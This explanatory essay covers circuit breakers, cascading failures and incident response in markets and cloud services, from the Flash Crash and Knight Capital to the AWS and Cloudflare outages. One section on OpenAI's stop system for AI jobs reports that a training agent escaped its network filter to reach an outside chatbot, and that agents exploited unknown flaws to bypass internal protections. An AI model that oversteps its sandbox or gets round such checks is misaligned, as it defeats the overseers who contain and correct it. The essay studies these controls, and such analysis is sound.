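The market-wide breaker did not trip in the Flash Crash of 2010, because the fall never reached its threshold, which was then 10%. CME's own software paused the E-mini instead, to prevent a chain of automatic sales. Many traders leave *stop orders*, which sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level, and each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. Before the trades happen, the software checks whether such a chain would carry the price outside a set range. If so, it stops matching orders for a few seconds, during which traders can still place and cancel them.

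During the five-second pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. Five seconds is long enough for trading programs to send new orders but too short for a person to find out why prices are falling, so a pause this short works only if programs place buy orders. This is also only one case, and the delayed trade reports that Aldrich and colleagues noticed could explain the recovery instead.

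### When traders race the halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A fall of 5% halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The breaker tripped on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four trading days. Both times, prices fell through the 7% threshold soon after trading resumed, and regulators suspended the breaker within a day of the second closure. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied both days and found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to its volatility.

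*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a circuit breaker could make a fall in prices worse, by comparing a model market with a breaker to the same market without one. Investors cannot sell during a halt, no matter what news arrives, so they sell some of their shares beforehand when a halt looks likely. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, who also risk being locked in. The lower price brings the halt closer, which gives other investors more reason to sell. This is called the *magnet effect*.

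A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a market is 2 percentage points above its threshold with an hour of trading left, and prices move at random without a trend. If a typical move over an hour is σ points, the chance of reaching the threshold *d* points below is

2Φ(−*d*/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d* = 2 and σ = 1, the chance is about 5%. If fear of the halt doubles σ to 2, the chance rises to 32%.

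The same formula shows why a threshold that suits one market may be too tight for another. If a typical daily move is 2%, a market touches −5% about three times a year but −7% only once in eight or nine years. If a typical move is 1%, it almost never touches either. Real prices make large moves more often than this, but the comparison supports Hui Chen's advice. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey), Chen, one of the researchers, says regulators should set wider thresholds in markets that normally move more, such as China's. China's second threshold was also only two percentage points beyond the first, so investors who had been through one halt had good reason to fear being unable to sell until the next day.

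The evidence for a magnet effect in America is mixed. Chen and colleagues examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that prices became more volatile, and large drops more likely, as the market approached a threshold. But it is hard to tell how much the breaker contributed, because a market that has fallen by 6% would probably be more volatile than one that has fallen by 1% even without it. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that in March 2020 traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell faster as they neared 7%, but cited the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days with halts, the market stayed near that level for most of the rest of the day.

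The evidence from after the halts is more encouraging. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading resumed in March 2020, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) examined halts in single shares and concluded that a halt may not improve trading in the share itself. But it also concluded that a halt helps keep trouble from spreading to other shares when the market is falling, which is a good reason to have one if the aim is to stop a cascade.

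So a strong magnet effect is plausible for China but unproven for America. Four halts in ten days are too few to tell, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a circuit breaker. Chen saw no obvious sign in the March 2020 data that the market had stopped working as the index neared the threshold, and suggests that it might have been fine without the halts. He would rather have regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading than rely on the price alone. CME does some of this by checking for chains of stop orders.

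### Breakers in software

Programs use circuit breakers to avoid overloading a service that is already failing. The terms come from electrical wiring, so a *closed* breaker lets calls through and an *open* one blocks them. A closed breaker tracks recent calls and opens if too many have failed, say half of the last 100. The program then gets an immediate error instead of contacting the service. After a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker becomes *half-open* and lets a few trial calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

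In the earlier example of a metastable failure, the database had just over 17 seconds of work waiting after the freeze. Pausing queries for 30 seconds would have emptied the queue and let the database recover.

A limit on retries is gentler, because new queries still get through. The retries must stay within the database's spare capacity, which was 20 queries a second. With 280 new queries a second, a limit of 5% would allow 14 retries, but a limit of 10% would allow 28, which is too many. *ChatGPT Down?* (Ganglani, 2026) recommends that programs that depend on OpenAI's service use breakers and retry at randomly varied intervals.

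A circuit breaker that works well in one program can cause trouble when a thousand programs use it. Suppose 1,000 copies of an application share a database, and all their breakers open at the same moment. Thirty seconds later, all the copies send a trial query at once. The database can answer only 300 within a second, so the other 700 time out and their breakers open again, although the database is healthy. If each copy instead waits a random time between 30 and 60 seconds, about 33 trial queries arrive each second and nearly all succeed.

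Switching to another supplier, which Ganglani also recommends, has a similar weakness. If two suppliers each serve half the market and one fails, the other suddenly receives twice its usual load. Breakers can also block calls that would have worked. If a service stores its data on five machines and one breaks, about 20% of calls fail. A breaker set to open at a 15% failure rate then blocks the other 80% as well.

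### An outage at Amazon Web Services

Late on 19 October 2025, automatic software at Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted the addresses of DynamoDB, one of its most widely used databases, in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened. Programs find the database by looking up its name in a directory, which returns the addresses of machines that can answer. A planning program keeps writing new lists of addresses. Three updaters, each in a different group of data centres, independently install the latest list so that updates continue if one fails.

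Before an updater starts work, it checks once that its list is newer than the one in use. That night, one updater passed the check and then ran unusually slowly. Before it reached the database's main entry, a second updater installed a much newer list there. The slow updater then replaced the new list with its old one. The second updater had already begun its routine deletion of outdated lists, and it deleted the old list that had just come into use. This emptied the entry and left the system in a state that none of the three updaters could repair.

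Every updater followed its rules. This race condition could not have occurred with a single updater, and AWS had added the other two for safety.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the recovery overloaded another system. AWS rents out virtual computers, and a manager program holds a *lease* on each physical server that runs them. The manager needs the database to check every server every few minutes, so leases had been expiring throughout the outage. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and it queued them to try again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it has the same form as the retry loop in a metastable failure.

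AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Engineers tried several remedies over 1 hour 49 minutes. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the managers, which emptied the queues, and the leases were back 1 hour 14 minutes later.

Then a safeguard failed. AWS's load balancers spread traffic over many machines, and automatic health checks take a machine out of service if it does not respond properly. New machines were now starting faster than the network could receive their settings, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed the checks. This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres, and this took even more working machines out of service. Some customers' remaining machines could not carry the load.

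AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover. The healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped.

Other safeguards also failed that night. The support centre moved to another region as planned. It was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system returned no usable response, but the system returned incorrect responses instead, so the support centre locked out legitimate customers. In Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, software tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. It could not start new ones, so it left some customers' databases unavailable while they waited for replacements.

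| Event | Time after the addresses disappeared |
|---|---|
| **Engineers identify the source of the outage** | 50 minutes |
| **Engineers restore the addresses** | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| **The manager has all its leases again** | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| **Engineers switch off automatic failover** | 9 hours 48 minutes |
| **New virtual computers start normally, without limits** | 14 hours 2 minutes |
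| **The last Redshift databases return** | 28 hours 17 minutes |

The addresses disappeared as soon as the updater deleted the list, but the last customers waited more than a day for service to recover. AWS names the race between updaters as the root cause, which explains why the outage began but not why most of it came after the addresses were back. Work accumulates while a system is down, so the system may face its heaviest load just as it restarts. Engineers therefore have to bring it back in stages, as they did here when they gradually relaxed the limits on new requests from 11:23 a.m. A market's reopening auction and a half-open breaker serve the same purpose.

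AWS is fixing the race condition and adding a test of the lease recovery. It also plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose ten healthy machines each run at 70% of capacity, so seven could handle all the work. If the load balancer can remove at most three, the rest can carry the load no matter how many health checks fail wrongly. But if five machines really break, two of them will stay in service, and requests sent to them will fail. The limit is worth having where removing every machine on a false alarm would do more harm than leaving some broken machines in service.

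### What OpenAI's 35 seconds cover

A stop button for AI agents is also a circuit breaker if monitoring software can trigger it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system is one of several defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also covers isolated test environments and the monitoring of models' behaviour.

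*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a monitoring model that reads another model's reasoning and actions. If it detects a problem, it either alerts staff or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

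The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time needed for detection and decision. An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how long those can take. An agent in training found a gap in its network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

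If someone had given a working stop order when they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended within 16 minutes of the first question instead of after 2 hours 42 minutes. Control Room is supposed to provide a reliable stop order. But the 35 seconds would have been less than 4% of those 16 minutes, so OpenAI would now gain far more from a faster alert than from an instant stop.

An error can still spread through a team of agents in 35 seconds. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, a false statement reached every agent within about three steps when all of them read one another's messages. If each step takes five seconds, the team can take seven steps before the output stops. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. The chatbot's operator would still have the agent's questions, and a program an agent had started on another machine could keep running.

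Control Room also stops all the jobs it covers if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, which engineers call *failing closed*. This suits research, where an idle job wastes little except time and computing power, but one fault could halt every frontier research job at once. Control Room does not cover OpenAI's public services, which have separate emergency arrangements. Failing closed would be riskier there because customers may depend on an answer, just as it was risky for Waymo's cars to stop and wait in a junction.

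### AI agents on call

Software companies keep engineers on call to respond when something breaks, often in the middle of the night. Boris Tane, who founded a company to automate this work, proposes that AI agents should respond first. They would investigate alerts, fix what they can and wake a person only for something "genuinely novel". In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects some companies to try this and agents to resolve many incidents, but he worries about the rest.

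Tane assumes that an agent will recognise when a problem is beyond it. Hochstein thinks the agent may instead try to fix the problem and make it worse. People would join late and have to understand both the original failure and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while it was still making changes. He argues that a controller needs to be complex to handle many kinds of trouble, but that this complexity makes it harder for people to predict. He points to an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in which agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and complete their tasks.

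An example shows where the two disagree. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and its engineers take an hour to fix each, for a total of 6,000 minutes. If agents respond first, they fix 90 in five minutes each, hand eight to engineers after five minutes, and make the last two worse. The engineers still need an hour for each of the eight, so the first 98 incidents take 970 minutes. The company has less downtime overall unless the last two average more than about 42 hours each. By this measure Tane seems to be right, but a single outage of 42 hours may do far more harm than 42 outages of an hour, since a hospital, for example, can work on paper for an hour but not easily for two days.

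Nobody has published the shares needed for such a calculation. Hochstein offers a forecast and comparisons with aircraft accidents, and Tane has a commercial interest. Experiments by Vasudev and colleagues give Hochstein some support, because they showed that automatic interventions can ruin work that was going well even when the monitor predicts failure accurately. But those interventions were crude, and they interrupted a single agent rather than repairing a service.

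An agent on call could also depend on the service it is meant to repair. In the AWS outage, engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. An agent that needed the missing database would also have been unavailable.

Agents can save engineers time without permission to change anything. OpenAI says its engineers use a fast version of its coding model to examine several possible causes at once, and that this has cut investigations from hours to minutes. OpenAI is promoting its own product, but investigations can take a long time. AWS's engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the missing addresses and then 1 hour 49 minutes to find a remedy for the leases. An agent that only read the logs and suggested explanations might have shortened both, and a wrong suggestion would have taken the engineers a few minutes to check.

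## What can be done before the cause is known?

When automatic safeguards fail to stop a cascade, people have to choose between acting at once and finding the cause first. An immediate stop usually interrupts work that was going well. Waiting allows a more precise remedy, but the damage grows in the meantime.

Suppose a failure has cost a company $1 million so far, and the losses double every 10 minutes. Engineers need 30 minutes to find the cause, and can then fix it instantly at no further cost. By that time the losses will have doubled three times, to $8 million. Shutting the system down now would cost $3 million in lost business, for a total of $4 million. In general, if the losses so far are *L*, the doubling time is *d* and the diagnosis takes *D*, stopping is better if it costs less than

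*L*(2^(*D*/*d*) − 1),

which here is $7 million.

If losses grow more slowly, waiting becomes cheaper than stopping. When they double every 30 minutes, waiting costs $2 million and stopping still costs $4 million. The two choices cost the same when losses double every 15 minutes.

The answer also changes if the stop might make the failure worse. Suppose the stop makes the losses double every 5 minutes until the engineers find the cause. The losses then reach $64 million, or $67 million including the cost of the stop. Stopping has the lower expected cost only if the chance of this doubling is below about 6%.

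Engineers rarely know how long a diagnosis will take, which is a reason to stop the system sooner. If a diagnosis is equally likely to take 10 or 50 minutes, the average is still 30 minutes, but the loss would be either $2 million or $32 million, an average of $17 million.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of American share trading, lost over $460 million because of a 45-minute error. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

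Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, and nobody had tested the function since.

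A marker on certain orders now activated the new code, but on the eighth server it still activated the old function, as it had years earlier. When the market opened, that server began sending orders continuously, and Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Marked orders then activated the old function on those servers too. If every server handled the same number of orders, this could have increased the faulty trading up to eightfold.

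Undoing the latest change is often sensible, but Knight's staff undid only half of it. They put the old code back on the servers while incoming orders still carried the marker, and the old code was harmless only if it received no marked orders.

A trial on one server might have revealed the mistake. In the earlier example, suppose a five-minute trial reliably shows whether a stop would make the failure worse, and does no harm itself. Losses grow by about $0.4 million during the trial. But if it shows that a stop would make the failure worse, the engineers can wait for the diagnosis and lose $8 million instead of $67 million. The trial is worth its cost if the chance of that result is above about 0.7%.

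Disconnecting from the market would have stopped Knight's trading whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect, and they had none. An internal system had also sent 97 emails about the error, starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

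### Limiting harm first

Many software engineers try to limit the harm of an outage before they look for its cause. In *Generic mitigations* (2020), Google's Jennifer Mace recommends preparing a few actions that help in many kinds of outage. She argues that diagnosis is very difficult to speed up, but that a team can build and practise these actions in advance.

Engineers still need a rough idea of what kind of failure they face. If a new release is causing errors, moving users to another region helps only until that region gets the release too.

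| Action | Why it can work without a diagnosis | When it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Shedding load** | An overloaded system can recover if demand falls far enough | The load was helping to keep the system stable, as in Spain, or nobody has tested the method |
| **Isolating a part** | A failure cannot spread across a link that is no longer there | The other parts depend on it or have to take over its work |
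| **Reverting to an earlier state** | The system worked in that state | Other parts have changed since, or the fault is older than that state |

YouTube had a 15-minute global outage in 2016. Its engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, which caused a cascading failure instead of fixing the problem. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, concludes that engineers should match the risk of a remedy to the severity of the outage and test the remedy before an emergency.

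Isolation backfired in the Microsoft outage of November 2026. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on the 12th until 16:10 on the 13th, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). That start is a day later than in the Associated Press list. A fix installed in July had a defect that could freeze the gateway servers through which users reach their email, but only under heavy load. Without the defect, the servers would have handled the load, which Microsoft (2026) attributes to a combination of planned maintenance, traffic moved from its Teams service and peak demand in North America.

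During a global Microsoft outage, software automatically sent traffic from frozen servers to healthy ones, which then froze too. More than 80% stopped responding within two hours, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Each remaining server could then face five times its usual traffic. Engineers restarted servers, but the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Turning some users away early would probably have kept more servers running, since the defect appeared only under heavy load.

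Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old. Engineers began installing a fix 15 hours after the outage started and brought the servers back in batches.

Reverting worked better at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a configuration file, and software across the network failed when it tried to load the file. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) recalls that staff first suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing because an automatic process was producing both good and bad versions of the file. The company's separately hosted status page also went down, by coincidence.

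Staff reduced the harm for some customers at 13:05 by switching two important services to an older version of the failing software, about half an hour before they became confident that the file was to blame. Most services recovered at 14:30, after staff had installed an earlier copy of the file everywhere.

Even an emergency switch can fail if engineers use it in a new way. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, when engineers followed standard procedure and used a "killswitch" to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They had never applied the killswitch to that type of rule before, and doing so exposed an old bug. The outage affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. It reached its full extent within a minute, and undoing the change ended it after 25 minutes.

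Applying a fix can take longer than finding the cause. After a Google Cloud outage began on 12 June 2025, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, but it took about 25 minutes to prepare a switch that would disable the faulty part, and 40 to install it everywhere, according to the timeline quoted in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025). A switch prepared in advance could have saved up to 15 minutes. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) points out that as the programs restarted in some larger regions, they all called on the same database and overloaded it.

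### Slack and separation

Designers can also make slow decisions less harmful. One way is to add *slack*, such as spare capacity that lets healthy parts take over the work of failed ones. To keep working after losing a share *f* of its capacity, a system needs 1/(1 − *f*) times the capacity it uses. It needs 16% more to survive losing 14%, roughly what Microsoft was missing before its outage, and 100% more to survive losing half.

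The missing capacity did no harm at Microsoft until traffic rose, which is some evidence that spare capacity matters. But it costs money, and managers may be tempted to use it up because it looks wasteful when nothing is failing. It also doesn't help with a fault that stops every server regardless of load.

A *buffer* provides slack in time by storing work until the system can handle it. Microsoft gave incoming emails extra time to arrive, so they were delayed instead of lost. A buffer with room for 180 requests fills in 30 minutes if requests arrive 6 a minute faster than the system can handle them, but in only 3 minutes if they arrive 60 a minute faster. Buffers therefore help most with failures that grow slowly, for which waiting already does less harm.

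Another approach is to divide a system into islands that can work alone, so that a cascade in one can't spread to the others. In March 2020, a hidden bug disabled a type of network device that Google used throughout one of its networks. Walcer and colleagues report that the outage was regional rather than total because Google had several separate backbones and could send important traffic over one that still worked.

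Islands cost more because they can't share spare capacity. Suppose four regions each need 100 servers at their busiest hour and 60 at other times, and their busiest hours do not overlap. They need 280 servers if they share capacity and 400 if they are separate islands. Microsoft had two independent gateway systems, and Teams could move between them, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's much larger email service, could not, "for scale reasons". Microsoft's regions were also supposed to be separate, but another problem kept the barriers between them from stopping the cascade.

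### Slower and reversible changes

A company can limit the harm from a bad change by introducing it gradually enough to notice trouble and reverse the change. Both of Cloudflare's outages began with a change that reached the whole network quickly. Under a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", Cloudflare (2025) is extending gradual installation and quick reversal to configuration data.

The file that failed in November helps Cloudflare identify automated traffic, and Prince explains that it has to go out quickly because attackers keep changing their tactics. Cloudflare sends out a new file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If one in 100,000 were bad, the company could expect about one outage a year from this file alone. Testing each file on a few machines for a minute would catch many of these errors but would give attackers an extra minute.

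Installing updates slowly creates another risk, because old and new versions have to work together in the meantime. Google had a payments outage in March 2022 after engineers removed a database field that they thought was unused, but that a slowly updated part of the system still needed. Hochstein wonders whether Google's plan to send data to regions in stages will one day cause an outage because the regions have different data.

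Knight had also installed its code in stages over several days, but this did not help. The servers received no marked orders until the new trading programme began on 1 August, so the staged installation did not test how they would handle such orders.

Delaying an irreversible action also leaves time to cancel it. If a team of AI agents holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, a monitor or a person can delete one that contains a false statement before it is sent. Urgent messages also arrive late unless the agents can skip the delay, but then a mistaken agent may skip it too.

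### Slowing a market down

In 2016, American regulators allowed a new stock exchange to delay orders by 350 microseconds, using a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. The delay was meant to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. A person would need about 3,000 times as long to react. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, warned that nobody knew how such delays would affect the market as a whole.

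Johnson gave an example from half a second of trading in shares of Suncor, an energy company. Delayed trade reports arrived in three bunches, and each bunch looked like a sudden burst of trading to programs that relied on the reports. The price behaved differently a few milliseconds after each bunch, and it collapsed after the last. This is one case, and the delays were not deliberate, so it shows how a delay might do harm rather than how often it does.

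*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a more thorough change. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the price of a share-index future jumps, prices for a fund that tracks the same index are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to trade at the old prices before the people who quoted them can cancel. People who lose money because they cancel too late have reason to quote less favourable prices or offer fewer shares.

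In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, then matches them all at a single price that balances supply and demand. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than everyone else gains an advantage only if news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which is 0.1% of the interval. If news arrives earlier, slower traders also have time to cancel or change their orders, and traders have to compete on price.

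In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that trading in batches instead of continuously would leave more orders waiting in the market, which should make very short crashes less likely. They add that continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast, while batches give them time to process orders. Their first point fits the finding of Henrichs and colleagues that ultrafast price jumps mostly come from a brief shortage of orders.

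In the 2013 version of their paper, which suggested auctions every second, Budish and colleagues showed that related prices move together over periods a person can notice but not over very short ones. This supports their account of the race, but it does not show that batching would prevent crashes. Batching also makes traders wait about half an interval on average, and someone who needs to trade in two markets at once may succeed in only one.

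Batch auctions would not give people time to intervene either. At ten auctions a second, the steep fall in the Flash Crash would have spanned about 2,700 auctions, and a program that sold without regard to price could have sold in every one.

### Who should decide?

The speed of a response also depends on who is allowed to order it. Perrow, who classified systems by their complexity and coupling, identified a dilemma. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before people can consult one another, so a central authority has to choose the responses in advance and staff have to carry them out as drilled. In a complex system, nobody can foresee every combination of failures, so the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and improvise. A complex, tightly coupled system needs both, but the same operator cannot follow a drill without question and also depart from it when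 it does not fit.

Each arrangement has failed in practice. The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by following their training. Knight's staff had no procedure to follow, and their improvised response increased the losses. In San Francisco, city dispatchers knew which roads were blocked but had no authority over Waymo's cars. The managers with that authority could learn of a blocked fire engine by telephone.

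The dilemma is less severe if a company sets a rule in advance for when to stop, lets anyone on duty apply it, and leaves the repair to people who understand the system. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing happened automatically when the account exceeded it. Enforcing the limit would not have required anyone to know where the shares came from. By the end, the unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, the account would have reached its limit in under a second, and a limit a hundred times higher in less than a minute and a half.

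Such a rule works only if stopping is safe. A broker can disconnect from the market at a known cost, but an airliner cannot stop in the air and a power grid cannot pause while its operators think. People given authority in advance must also be able to use it during the failure. When a fault logged millions of people out of Google's services in 2017, engineers had expected to coordinate the response with Google's own chat and video tools. Walcer and colleagues therefore recommend backup channels that do not depend on the failing system.

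Google's *Incident Response* recommends establishing a clear line of command and defined roles before anything goes wrong, so that responders can concentrate on the problem instead of on who is in charge. It also recommends regular drills, in which less experienced engineers can practise safely. Google is describing its own methods and does not compare them with those of companies that work differently.

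The Berkeley researchers who studied high-reliability organisations had a stronger reply to Perrow. They argued that an organisation can be centralised at some times and decentralised at others, as when a ship's officers give the orders in routine work but front-line sailors can decide in a crisis. But people need constant training to recognise when to switch. An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same operations every day, whereas a software company may face a new kind of outage with tools that nobody on duty has used.

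Perrow preferred to change the system, or to abandon it if its accidents would be catastrophic and nobody could make it safer. Slack and islands loosen the coupling, which gives local staff time to think and makes central drills less necessary. But barriers, limits and emergency switches are extra parts, so Perrow's warning about redundancy applies to them too, as Cloudflare found with its killswitch.
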